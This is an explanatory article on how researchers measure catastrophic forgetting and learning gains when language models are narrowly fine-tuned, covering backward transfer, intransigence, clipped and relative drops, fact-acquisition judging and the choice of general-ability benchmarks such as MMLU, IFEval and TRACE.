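# Measuring catastrophic forgetting after narrow fine-tuning of language models

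## What is catastrophic forgetting, and what do stability and plasticity mean for a language model?

Catastrophic forgetting is a neural network's tendency to quickly and drastically lose what it learned earlier when trained on something new. In a language model, the problem usually appears after fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an existing model to a particular use. For example, a company might train a general chat model on legal contracts and find that it drafts clauses better but does arithmetic worse. Plasticity is how well the model learns the new material, and stability is how well it keeps the abilities it already had. A study of forgetting has to measure both, because a model can keep all its old abilities by failing to learn the new material.

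### Training and testing a language model

A language model is a neural network, a very large calculation whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Pretraining gives the weights their first useful values. The model processes a vast amount of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

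Pretraining produces a model that continues text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a raw pretrained model, prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplied George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, an executive order and other scraps of internet text. Tülu 3 405B, a model that had received further training, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

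That further training is called fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can be broad, as when a company turns a raw model into a general assistant. Narrow fine-tuning uses data from one task or domain, called the target task, and can begin from either a raw model or one that already follows instructions. The starting model is the model just before narrow fine-tuning, and forgetting is always measured against it.

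Fine-tuning methods differ in where the training signal comes from. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses prompts paired with good answers from people or a stronger model, and training raises the probability of each answer, token by token. For a prompt $x$ and an example answer $y^*$, training lowers the loss $-\log \pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)$, where $\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ assigns to that answer.

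Preference optimization trains a language model on comparisons between answers. A person or another model picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training makes answers like the preferred one more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a separate reward model to predict these choices, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

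In reinforcement learning (RL) the model produces its own answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes the better-scoring answers more likely. RLHF is one kind of RL; the other common kind uses verifiable rewards. The difference lies in the judge, as Verma (2026) explains in *What Broke & Why*: RLHF trains against a learned judge, and RL with verifiable rewards trains against a program, such as a unit test or an exact-match check. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, write the quantity that RL maximizes as

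$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x)]$$

The first term is the average reward over answers sampled from the model, with $r$ equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term penalizes drift from the starting model, $\pi_{\theta_0}$. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution over outputs is from another, and $\beta$ sets how strong the penalty is ($\beta$ is zero in some runs). Answers sampled from the model being trained are called on-policy data, and SFT on answers from people or another model doesn't use any.

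Developers also choose which weights to train. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of them. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains a small addition. For example, if the model contains a table of weights $W$ with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, LoRA might learn two thin tables, $B$ with 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and $A$ with 8 rows and 4,096 columns. The model then computes with $W + BA$. Together, $A$ and $B$ hold 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in $W$. Developers can use LoRA with SFT, preference optimization or RL.

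Researchers measure the effects of fine-tuning by running the model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. The most common score is accuracy, the share of answers that are correct. Researchers report differences between scores in percentage points. A drop from 60% to 54% is six percentage points, but 10% of the earlier score. An out-of-domain benchmark tests an ability that the fine-tuning data does not teach. A study's general-ability suite is the set of out-of-domain benchmarks it uses to represent everything the model could do before fine-tuning.

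### From addition facts to a dilemma

Neural-network researchers in the 1980s knew that training on a second task would move the weights away from the values that suited the first, but they initially expected the damage to be mild. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues suggested in 1986 that the many small weight changes would mostly cancel out in their effect on earlier tasks, as van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) recount in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*.

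*Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes how McCloskey and Cohen tested for catastrophic forgetting in 1989 using single-digit addition. They first trained a network on the 17 "ones" facts, from 1+1 to 9+1 and from 1+2 to 1+9, until it got all of them right. They then trained it on only the 17 "twos" facts, from 2+1 to 2+9 and from 1+2 to 9+2. Within five learning trials, accuracy on the ones facts fell from 100% to 20%. After five more trials it was 1%, and by the fifteenth trial the network answered none of the ones facts correctly.

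People forget too, but more slowly. In 1959 Barnes and Underwood had volunteers learn pairs of nonsense syllables and adjectives (such as "dax" with "regal"), then learn new adjectives for the same syllables. Memory of the first pairs faded gradually. Because of this contrast, McCloskey and Cohen (1989) called the network's forgetting catastrophic. A year later, *Connectionist models of recognition memory* (Ratcliff, 1990) reported the same rapid loss of well-learned items. As Ratcliff's networks learned more, their ability to tell studied items from new ones also either declined or rose and then fell, instead of improving steadily as one would expect.

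These first experiments counted an item as forgotten when the network's output no longer matched the answer it had learned. Hetherington and Seidenberg soon proposed measuring "savings" instead, based on how long the network takes to relearn the old items. By this measure, some networks that seemed to have lost everything had lost rather little, since a short retraining brought the answers back. According to French, later work showed that not all catastrophic forgetting can be reversed so quickly.

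The experiments reflect a design problem for any system that learns, which Carpenter and Grossberg (1986) call the stability-plasticity dilemma in *Adaptive Resonance Theory*. A recognition system has to be plastic enough to learn about significant new events but stay stable in response to irrelevant or often repeated ones. In *The stability-plasticity dilemma*, Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin (2013) explain that a system with too much plasticity constantly forgets, while one with too much stability cannot properly learn anything new. They call the second failure entrenchment, in which what the network learned first is so fixed in the weights that later items barely change them.

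### Why shared weights make new learning disturb old

A neural network uses many of the same weights for everything it has learned. French traces both the best and the worst of its behaviour to this sharing, which lets the network generalize from familiar cases to unfamiliar ones but also means that new training can disrupt old knowledge.

A network with two weights is enough to show catastrophic forgetting. Suppose the network multiplies its two inputs by $w_1$ and $w_2$ and adds the results. Training on an old item, the input (1, 1) with correct output 1, ended at $w_1 = 0$ and $w_2 = 1$, which gives 0 + 1 = 1. The network is then trained on a new item, the input (1, 0), whose correct output is also 1. It initially outputs 0, and only $w_1$ has any effect on this input, so training raises $w_1$ to 1. This corrects the output for the new item, but the old item also uses $w_1$, so its output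 becomes 1 + 1 = 2. The network has forgotten the old item, although it was never trained to give a wrong answer for it.

This forgetting was avoidable, because the setting $w_1 = 1$, $w_2 = 0$ gets both items right. Training that alternates between the two will find it. If each step fixes the current item with the smallest possible change, every round halves the remaining error on the old one. Real networks that forget when trained on two tasks in turn can also learn both when the examples are interleaved, so van de Ven and colleagues rule out lack of capacity as the cause. Separate weights for the two items would also have helped. If the old item had been (0, 1), raising $w_1$ would not have affected it, but the two items would then have had nothing in common for the network to generalize from.

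The model eventually runs out of capacity. If we keep both items, (1, 1) and (1, 0), and add a third, (0, 1), also with the answer 1, no pair of weights gets all three right, because $w_1$ and $w_2$ would each have to equal 1 and also add up to 1. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) doubt that learning and remembering are inherently at odds. They think a trade-off appears when nothing in the training objective rewards the model for keeping its old outputs, or when the model has no spare capacity left. If they are right, measured forgetting reflects a particular model and training recipe, rather than an inherent effect of learning.

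### How the language-model case differs from classical continual learning

Continual learning is the field that developed around this problem. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes its classical form, in which tasks $\mathcal{T}_1, \ldots, \mathcal{T}_K$ arrive in order, each with its own data and loss. While the model trains on task $k$, it has restricted or no access to data from earlier tasks. The aim is to keep the total expected loss over the first $k$ tasks low. Split MNIST, a standard exercise, divides a collection of handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each. The experimenter has test images for all ten digits and can therefore test for everything the network could forget.

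Some researchers train language models on the same kind of sequence. In *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) train models on streams of 5 to 15 tasks, such as sorting sentences by topic or by what the user wants, and retest them on earlier tasks along the way. Ordinary use of a language model doesn't involve most of this setup.

Nobody has a list of the earlier tasks a language model might forget. Pretraining teaches a model whatever helps it predict text, from Spanish grammar to the commands of a cloud-computing service. No one set these as tasks, and a list of them would have no natural end. Accuracy was a fair summary in early continual learning, where a vision model was judged on a single metric. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, argue that it is too narrow for a language model, whose usefulness also depends on reasoning,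 robustness and default habits such as the length of its answers. They count as forgetting any systematic drift that harms capabilities, behaviour or reliability. Marek and colleagues define it as a change in the model's outputs on earlier data. These definitions can lead to different conclusions about the same model. If a model still gets every answer right but now uses twice as many words, it has forgotten nothing by accuracy, but it has forgotten by Marek and colleagues' definition because its outputs have changed. By the *CapTrack* definition, it has forgotten only if the extra words make it worse to use.

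Pretraining text is also often massive, proprietary or unavailable, so a developer who downloads a model usually cannot retest it on that text or mix the text into the new training, as was done to fix forgetting in the two-weight network. Any replay of old examples has to use substitutes, such as other public text or text the model generates.

There may also be only one training stage. In a classical sequence, the experimenter taught the network each task and measured its performance at the time, so McCloskey and Cohen knew that their network had reached 100% on the ones addition facts. A developer who fine-tunes a downloaded model once has no such record and has to test both the starting model and the finished one on the same questions. But Hou and colleagues point out that SFT is typically only the first of several stages, with preference or reward training after it and new versions after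 release, and that each round can erode what the earlier ones established. With several stages, a study's choice of starting model matters a good deal, because a raw pretrained model and its instruction-following successor have different abilities to lose.

Researchers have to rely on benchmarks, which test only a sample of what the model could lose. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* that one piece of knowledge does not make up for the loss of another. Knowing one US president does not compensate for forgetting a different one, and remembering a rule of the numerical library NumPy does not offset the loss of some cloud service's syntax. Image classification is different because one picture of a cat can reasonably stand in for another. A few hundred history questions cover only the parts that the benchmark's writers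 chose from a body of knowledge no one can list in full. A steady score on them is decent evidence that the model has kept its knowledge of history, but weak evidence that it has kept its knowledge of programming.

### Who needs the measurement

Forgetting is of most immediate concern to developers who adapt other companies' models. Retraining the whole network from scratch on old and new data together avoids the problem, and van de Ven and colleagues report that practitioners in industry tend to do this periodically despite the computing it requires. Someone fine-tuning a third-party language model generally has neither the data nor the budget to do so. Thede and colleagues, most of whom work at the information company Thomson Reuters, call this use of third-party models ubiquitous and study it in law and medicine. Specialized models still need general abilities. Harmon and colleagues note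 that a model for a narrow domain has to put its output in context, communicate with all kinds of users, and follow cultural norms and safety standards.

To compare training methods fairly, researchers have to measure both the gain on the target task and the decline on other tasks, because a method can cause little forgetting merely by teaching the model very little. Chen and colleagues, for example, need both measurements to determine whether SFT or RL causes more forgetting.

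Forgetting also matters to evaluators who check that a model behaves safely. They do much of their testing before a model's release, and customers fine-tune it afterwards. The model learned to refuse dangerous requests in training, and that behaviour depends on weights that fine-tuning may change. Chen and colleagues included two safety datasets in their tests because fine-tuning often erodes safety behaviour. An evaluator who approved the starting model therefore has to test the fine-tuned one as well.

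## How are gain on the target task and loss elsewhere turned into numbers?

Most studies of forgetting subtract one benchmark score from another, once for the target task and once for the general-ability suite. Chen and colleagues write the two differences as

$$\Delta_g = A(\pi_\theta,\mathcal{T}) - A(\pi_{\theta_0},\mathcal{T})$$

$$\Delta_d = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left[A(\pi_{\theta_0},\mathcal{T}'_j) - A(\pi_\theta,\mathcal{T}'_j)\right]$$

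where $A$ is accuracy, $\pi_{\theta_0}$ is the starting model, $\pi_\theta$ is the fine-tuned model, $\mathcal{T}$ is the target task and $\mathcal{T}'_1,\ldots,\mathcal{T}'_M$ are the benchmarks in the suite. The first quantity is the target gain and the second is the general drop. The general drop subtracts in the opposite order, so a positive number means a loss. Not every paper follows this convention. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026), for example, reports changes on general benchmarks as after minus before, which makes losses negative.

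Chen and colleagues fine-tune a model on IFEval (following explicit instructions), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) or Countdown (arithmetic puzzles). They split each of these datasets into training and test questions, so the model never trains on the questions that measure its gain. To measure loss elsewhere, they test the model on the two datasets they left out, plus a mathematics benchmark and two safety datasets. This suite changes with the target, so a five-point average drop after training on MMLU covers different benchmarks from a five-point average drop after training on Countdown.

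Suppose a company fine-tunes a chat model on legal contracts. The model's score on a contract test rises from 30% to 55%, a target gain of 25 points, while its scores on four out-of-domain benchmarks change as follows.

| Benchmark | Before | After | Drop in points | Drop, counting gains as zero | Drop as a share of the earlier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 60 | 58 | 2 | 2 | 3.3% |
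| Commonsense | 80 | 82 | −2 | 0 | −2.5% |
| Instruction following | 70 | 56 | 14 | 14 | 20.0% |
| Code | 40 | 36 | 4 | 4 | 10.0% |
| Average | 62.5 | 58 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 7.7% |

The general drop is 4.5 points. The clipped mean, which ignores improvements, is 5.0 points, the mean relative drop is 7.7%, and the largest single decline is 14 points.

### Backward transfer and the forgetting measure

The general drop is a special case of older metrics for models that learn a sequence of tasks. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, test the model on all $K$ tasks each time it finishes one. They record the results in a matrix, where $R_{i,j}$ is the accuracy on task $j$ just after training on task $i$. Average accuracy is the mean of the last row. Backward transfer compares each earlier task's final score with its score when the model had just learned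 it:

$$\mathrm{BWT} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i=1}^{K-1}\left(R_{K,i}-R_{i,i}\right)$$

A negative value means that later training did harm. To apply the formula to a single round of fine-tuning, treat the $M$ benchmarks in the suite as the earlier tasks and the target task as the last one, so that $K = M+1$. Then $R_{K,i}$ is the fine-tuned model's score on benchmark $i$. The starting model's score has to stand in for $R_{i,i}$, which nobody recorded. This gives

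$$\mathrm{BWT} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left[A(\pi_\theta,\mathcal{T}'_j)-A(\pi_{\theta_0},\mathcal{T}'_j)\right] = -\Delta_d$$

Backward transfer in the contract example is therefore −4.5 points. (The term has another meaning in item-by-item counts, where Harmon and colleagues use it for the share of questions that turn from wrong to right.)

Using the starting model's score means ignoring anything the model lost earlier. If the raw pretrained model scored 45 on code and instruction training had already cost it 5 points, the table above would still show a drop of 4. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, instead measure from the best score the model has ever had. With $a_{l,j}$ as the accuracy on task $j$ after training on task $l$, the forgetting of task $j$ after task $k$ is

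$$f_j^k = \max_{l\in\{1,\ldots,k-1\}} a_{l,j} - a_{k,j}$$

In one example, accuracy on a task goes from 0.7 to 0.8, 0.6 and then 0.5 as the model learns three more tasks. Backward transfer compares the last score with the first, which gives a loss of 0.2. The forgetting measure compares the last score with the highest earlier one, which gives a loss of 0.3 because the second task raised accuracy before the later ones lowered it. When there is only one earlier checkpoint, its score is the highest by default, so the average of this measure also equals the general drop. With several checkpoints, the measure tends to be slightly too high because the best of several noisy scores is partly luck.

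Researchers still use backward transfer for language models that go through several rounds of training. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on eight tasks in a row, including summarizing meetings and completing code. With ordinary SFT, their backward transfer is −13.9, −10.9 and −17.1 points. These figures measure only the loss of what the models learned during the sequence, so a model could score zero and still lose abilities it had before the sequence began. *Estimating and Orthogonalizing Unknown Pre-training Gradients for Continual Fine-tuning* (2026) therefore reports two rates, one for the tasks in its sequence and one for MMLU, with the original model's accuracy as the baseline.

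### Comparing the gain with a reference run

Backward transfer does not measure how much the model learned. As one comparison, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato train a separate small network for each of 20 digit-recognition tasks. Training one network cannot affect the others, so backward transfer is zero, but average accuracy is only 56%. Their own method, which shares one network across the tasks, reaches 86%.

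Something similar happens in the eight-task sequence with a method that trains the model to match a teacher copy of itself. On one of the three models, it has the best backward transfer of any method, at −1.0. But its final score on meeting summaries is 28, compared with 59 for ordinary SFT, probably because the model never learned to summarize the meetings well.

Chaudhry and colleagues call the inability to learn a new task intransigence, and measure it against a reference model:

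$$I_k = a_k^* - a_{k,k}$$

The first term, $a_k^*$, is the accuracy on task $k$ of a reference model trained on the data from all $k$ tasks together. The second is the model's accuracy on task $k$ just after training on it. A lower value is better, and a negative value means that learning the tasks in order helped.

If both runs start from the same model, its score cancels and intransigence is the reference run's target gain minus that of the method under study, $I = \Delta_g^* - \Delta_g$. If a reference run on the contract data reaches 60%, its gain is 30 points. The company's model gained 25, so its intransigence is 5 points. The company could also report that its method achieved 83% of the reference gain.

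The exact reference model can't be trained for a language model without the pretraining data. Chaudhry and colleagues allow an approximation when training the reference is impractical. Full fine-tuning on the target data with no protection against forgetting is a natural choice, though a better method can outperform it. If the reference run is badly tuned, every other method will look better at learning the target task than it is.

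### Relative drops

Four points are a tenth of the contract model's code score but would be only a twentieth of its commonsense score. *Learning What to Forget* (2026), a paper on deliberately removing knowledge from models, scales its scores to account for such differences in starting score. For example, a final score of 0.2 on the material to be removed is excellent if the model began at 0.9 but mediocre if it began at 0.4.

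The 7.7% in the table is the mean of the four relative drops, which gives extra weight to benchmarks where the starting model scored low. Dividing the average absolute drop by the average starting score instead gives 4.5/62.5, or 7.2%.

Relative drops can mislead on multiple-choice tests, where guessing alone gets some answers right. *Slimming Down LLMs Without Losing Their Minds* (2025) defines the forgetting rate as the drop in score divided by the original score, and treats a rate above 50% as catastrophic. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with open answers, a fine-tuned model's score fell from 33.5% to 3.7%, a forgetting rate of 89%. On MMLU's multiple-choice computer science questions, its score fell from 47% to 34%, a rate of 28%.

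But MMLU questions have four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. The model started 22 points above guessing and ended 9 above it, so it lost 59% of its advantage. This estimate is rough because the 13-point drop has a margin of about 7 points. Even a fall to the guessing rate would have lowered the model's score by only 47%, so this test could not have shown catastrophic forgetting by the paper's threshold. Subtracting the guessing rate from both scores before calculating the loss fixes this, but the result becomes unstable if the starting model was barely better than guessing.

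### Clipped means and worst cases

An ordinary average lets a gain on one benchmark cancel a loss on another. In the contract example, two points gained on commonsense offset the two lost on knowledge. Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026), in *InstructReplay*, prevent this by counting every improvement as zero. With $G_k^0$ and $G_k$ as the scores on benchmark $k$ before and after, they measure forgetting on five benchmarks as

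$$F = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}\max(0,\,G_k^0-G_k)$$

They also report $W$, the largest single decline.

The choice of summary statistic can make a large difference. When Shi and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen3-4B on biomedical facts in one run, three of the five benchmark scores rose, instruction following fell by 10 points, and the score on HumanEval+, a programming test, fell from 59.4% to 17.2%. The ordinary average drop is 7.1 points and the clipped mean is 10.4. A developer who saw only these averages might accept the model, but the largest drop, 42.2 points on HumanEval+, shows that it lost most of its ability to pass that test.

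Clipping instead overstates forgetting when changes are small. The same model, trained on technical documents with Shi and colleagues' own method, improved by 0.6 points on average across the five benchmarks, yet its clipped forgetting score is 1.4. Even if a model's abilities had not changed, some of its scores would rise and fall by chance. These changes roughly cancel in an ordinary average, but a clipped mean counts every rise as zero and so comes out above zero. Chance affects the largest decline even more, because each additional benchmark is another opportunity for an unlucky result. The largest decline across 20 benchmarks is therefore not directly comparable with the largest across five.

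The result also depends on whether clipping comes before or after averaging. *Learning What to Forget* clips too, but it calculates damage to the material the model should keep from the average score. In the contract example, averaging first leaves the drop at 4.5 points, because the average drop is already positive and clipping doesn't change it.

### Judging whether a model has learned new facts

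A program can mark multiple-choice answers, but free-form answers need a judge. Shi and colleagues train three small models on 9,600 question-and-answer pairs from either technical documents or biomedical articles. The biomedical articles were published between May and August 2026, after all three models were released. The test has 512 questions about the taught facts, phrased in new words.

Each test question has a fact card that lists the propositions a good answer should contain, with supporting quotations from the source, and marks the essential ones as core. Three language models from different families compare each answer with its card. They confirm an answer when at least two of them find that it supports every core fact. If $C^0$ and $C$ are the numbers of confirmed answers before and after training, acquisition is

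$$A = 100\,\frac{C-C^0}{512}$$

This target gain counts answers judged correct instead of exact matches. For SmolLM3-3B, standard fine-tuning on the biomedical articles raised the count from 83 to 190, an acquisition of 20.9 points. The same run lowered the model's IFEval score from 71% to 9%.

Standard fine-tuning can also serve as the reference run. Averaged over the three models and two domains, it gains 15.2 points on the target task and loses 28.1 elsewhere. LoRA loses only 13.7 points, about half as much, but gains 5.1, about a third as much. Shi and colleagues' method, which mixes the starting model's own answers to general instructions into the training data, gains 15.5 points and loses 2.4.

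No model can have an acquisition score above 73% on the technical documents, because 138 of the 512 questions lack a usable fact card and Shi and colleagues count these as unconfirmed whatever the model answers. Questions on which the judges reach no majority also count as unconfirmed. Across the three models, this happened to 30 technical-document questions with usable fact cards under Shi and colleagues' method, and to 128 under a variant that replays unprompted text. Some of the apparent difference in learning between the two methods could therefore come from how easily the judges could assess the answers.

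The standard for a correct answer can reverse a comparison between training methods. In addition to the core standard, Shi and colleagues apply a strict one, which requires every listed detail and no important unsupported claims. When SmolLM3-3B learns from the technical documents, it gains 8.8 points by the core standard with RAFT, a method that trains on refined versions of the answers, and 7.6 with standard fine-tuning. By the strict standard, it gains 3.5 points with RAFT and 10.4 with standard fine-tuning.

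### What makes a target gain hard to read

Some researchers track loss on the target data instead of accuracy. Either measure can change with little or no change in the other. Suppose training raises the probability a model gives the right option on a multiple-choice question from 0.30 to 0.45, while the probability of a wrong option falls from 0.50 to 0.46. The loss on the right answer, $-\ln p$, falls from 1.20 to 0.80, but the model still picks the wrong option, so accuracy stays the same. A slight further shift would make the model pick the right option while hardly changing the loss. Loss shows learning earlier than accuracy does, but it also falls when a model only gets better at imitating the wording of the example answers.

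Accuracy depends on how many attempts the model gets. Pass@1 is the share of questions it answers correctly in one try, and pass@16 is the share for which at least one of 16 sampled answers is correct. If a model starts with a 10% chance of solving any question on each try, its pass@1 is 10% and its pass@16 is $1-0.9^{16}$, or 81%. If it solves half the questions every time and the other half never after fine-tuning, both scores are 50%. Fine-tuning has then raised pass@1 on the target task by 40 points and lowered pass@16 by 31, because the model has lost its occasional successes on the half it no longer solves. Pass@1 is the relevant score when users will see one answer, and pass@16 is relevant when they can generate many and check them.

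A gain also means little if the test questions are too close to the training data. How close they should be depends on what the training is supposed to teach. A test of a skill such as arithmetic should use new problems. A test of facts has to cover the same facts as the training data, since the model had no way to learn others, but it should ask about them in different words so that reciting a memorized answer is not enough.

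Rewording a test question can reveal part of its answer. One of Shi and colleagues' training questions asks how a graphics system called INGP renders scenes in real time, and the answer is multi-resolution voxel hashing. The matching test question names this technique and asks how it helps, so the model has to supply only the other half of the fact. When the researchers inspected 16 test questions from each domain, they found one technical question that revealed part of the scored fact, no biomedical questions that did, and two uncertain cases.

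The starting score limits how much a model can gain, so a model that begins at 95% can gain at most 5 points. Equal gains can also remove different shares of a model's errors. Going from 90% to 95% halves the errors, while going from 40% to 45% removes a twelfth of them. Shi and colleagues left room for improvement by accepting their biomedical test only if every starting model scored below 30% on it. This makes learning easier to detect, but gains on a test chosen for its unfamiliar facts will be larger than gains on partly familiar material.

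Part of a gain on the target task may come from learning the expected answer format. Before fine-tuning, a model that solves a problem but puts the result somewhere the marking program does not check gets no credit. A few hundred examples may teach it the format and produce a large gain without adding any knowledge.

Shi and colleagues' two standards show a related effect. On the biomedical questions, pooled over the three models, the starting models gave 235 answers that met the core standard, and 99 of those also met the strict one. After standard fine-tuning the counts were 570 and 528, gains of 335 and 429. Much of the extra gain on the strict standard probably came from answering in the style of the training data, without unsupported additions. Including a few example answers in the starting model's prompt when measuring the baseline would help separate this kind of improvement from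 new knowledge.

### Plasticity as a lasting capacity to learn

Target gain describes one model's progress on one task. Plasticity can also mean a model's general readiness to learn from further training, a property it has before anyone chooses a task. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) study this general readiness in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*. They pretrained versions of Llama-2 and OLMo-2 models, with up to 4 billion parameters, that differed only in weight decay. This setting shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each training step, and its usual value is 0.1. They then fine-tuned the versions on the same twelve tasks, six of which required step-by-step reasoning.

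Pretraining with more weight decay than usual made the models perform better after fine-tuning. On the reasoning tasks, the best value was 1.0 for models pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter and 0.3 for one pretrained on 140. The loss at the end of pretraining did not reliably predict performance after fine-tuning. For the longer-trained model, the default weight decay gave the lowest loss, 2.609, compared with 2.621 at 0.3 and 2.706 at 1.0, but both higher values led to noticeably better performance after fine-tuning.

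Han and colleagues measure plasticity by the score after fine-tuning, without subtracting the score before it. Comparing models this way can give a different result from comparing their target gains. If one model goes from 40% to 60% and another from 50% to 60%, they are equally plastic by final score, but the first gained twice as much. The starting score can affect both measures, since a high final score may reflect a strong start and a large gain may reflect a weak one.

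The ambiguity matters little for this study. In the three groups of shorter-trained models for which Han and colleagues report starting scores on general benchmarks, raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 changed average accuracy by only about one point. For the longer-trained model, it lowered accuracy from 61% to 56%, but the model with higher weight decay still finished ahead of the default on the reasoning tasks. It appears to have started lower and ended higher, which counts as greater plasticity by either measure.

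Greater plasticity may reduce stability. Han and colleagues compared accuracy on five general benchmarks before and after fine-tuning, and found that the more plastic models sometimes lost more accuracy. Their results cover small models and supervised fine-tuning, so they don't show that the same setting would help a much larger model or one trained with RL.

Narrow fine-tuning could also reduce a model's ability to learn the next task. Han and colleagues cite earlier work in which image models became worse at learning new data after repeated rounds of training. To test for this in a language model, the company with the contract model could fine-tune both it and the original chat model on the same tax data. If the original then reaches 70% on a tax test and the contract model reaches 64%, the contract training has made the model 6 points worse at learning tax. This is intransigence again,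 measured against the original model's run, and neither the 25-point target gain nor the 4.5-point general drop measures it.

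## Which benchmarks should stand for general ability?

The measured drop in general ability depends on which benchmarks a study uses, and researchers have no standard suite. *Industrial-Instruction* (2026), which fine-tunes a model on industrial data from Panasonic, checks general knowledge with MMLU alone. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) averages three tests of commonsense and school science. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) averages nine categories, including code, mathematics, instruction following and two kinds of safety test.

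### What the common benchmarks test

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Usual marking |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Answer questions on 57 subjects, from elementary to professional level | Choice of option |
| HellaSwag | Pick the most plausible continuation of an everyday event | Choice of option |
| WinoGrande | Work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to | Choice of option |
| ARC-Challenge | Answer school science questions | Choice of option |
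| TruthfulQA | Pick the true answer over a common falsehood | Choice of option |
| GSM8K | Solve school word problems | Final number |
| MATH | Solve harder mathematics problems | Final answer |
| HumanEval | Write a Python function from a description | Unit tests |
| IFEval | Obey checkable constraints, such as rules about punctuation or letter case | A program checks each constraint |

On the first five benchmarks, the marking program usually takes the option the model rates most probable as its answer, so the model doesn't write anything. Biderman and colleagues score all three of their tests this way. A model could lose the ability to write a working program or keep to a requested format, and its score on their suite might not change.

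Something close to this happened when Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 1,501 bar-exam questions with worked explanations. SFT raised its bar-exam score from 49.7% to 73.0%. MMLU, HellaSwag and WinoGrande each changed by about a point or less, but IFEval fell by 22.9 points, MATH by 19.4 and code by 14.7. The verdict on this one model depends on the suite:

| Suite | Average drop in points |
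|---|---|
| MMLU alone | 0.2 |
| HellaSwag and WinoGrande | 0.4 |
| MMLU, MATH and code | 11.4 |
| MMLU, IFEval and code | 12.6 |
| All nine categories | 9.9 |

Joshi and colleagues chose the settings for this training run to maximize the sum of target gain and retention. With their most aggressive settings, benchmarks that require a written answer fell by 20 to 49 points on average, while multiple-choice benchmarks fell by 3 to 8.

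Some papers still make strong claims based on small suites. *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) trains Qwen3-8B to write code for FORM, a computer-algebra system, using a memory-saving version of LoRA. It reports drops of 2.6 points on MMLU, 1.5 on a sample of 200 GSM8K problems and 0.6 on HumanEval (one problem out of 164), and concludes that the method effectively prevents catastrophic forgetting. This suite is better than MMLU alone because two of its three tests require written answers. But it doesn't test instruction following, other languages or safety, so the conclusion is much broader than the evidence.

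*Made in Hungary* (2026) re-tests two models that other teams had adapted to Hungarian through further pretraining without measuring what the models lost. One team had relied on LoRA to limit the loss. One of the models did worse than its starting model on every benchmark, and the other did worse on all but one. The LoRA model's largest drop was on HumanEval, which tests coding. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) reports no catastrophic forgetting, and a few small gains, in a set of clinical models tested on German versions of MMLU, ARC, GSM8K and HellaSwag. None of these benchmarks tests coding, so they could not have detected the kind of loss that was largest in the Hungarian LoRA model.

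At the other extreme, *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports an average loss of 33.2 points on general abilities, including instruction following and multilingual understanding. These studies also differ in their models and training data, so the choice of benchmarks can't explain the whole gap. The same paper also uses MathIF, in which the model must solve a mathematics problem while following an extra rule, such as writing only in lowercase. A model that has improved at mathematics but no longer follows rules fails these questions. Separate tests would show one gain and one loss, which could make the model look more useful than it is.

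### TRACE: three scores instead of one

*TRACE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to score general ability, instruction following and safety separately. It trains chat models on eight tasks in a row, with 5,000 examples per task. The tasks include classifying statements about monetary policy, summarizing council meetings and completing Python code. Each score is the average change from before training to after, across its own group of tests. Researchers still use the task sequence, for example in *SAE-FD* (2026).

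The general-ability group contains MMLU, GSM8K, BIG-Bench Hard (23 difficult reasoning tasks), TyDiQA (multilingual question answering), BoolQ (reading comprehension) and PIQA (physical commonsense). After full fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B-Chat's average on these six fell by only 2.6 points. Its MMLU score barely changed, from 46.6% to 46.4%, while GSM8K fell from 26.1% to 3.5% and BIG-Bench Hard from 40.2% to 30.1%. Averaging only MMLU, BoolQ and PIQA would have given a gain of 2.5 points, while averaging only MMLU, GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard would have given a loss of 10.9. MMLU scores can also fall sharply, as they did for the 13-billion-parameter version of the same model, which lost 12.7 points.

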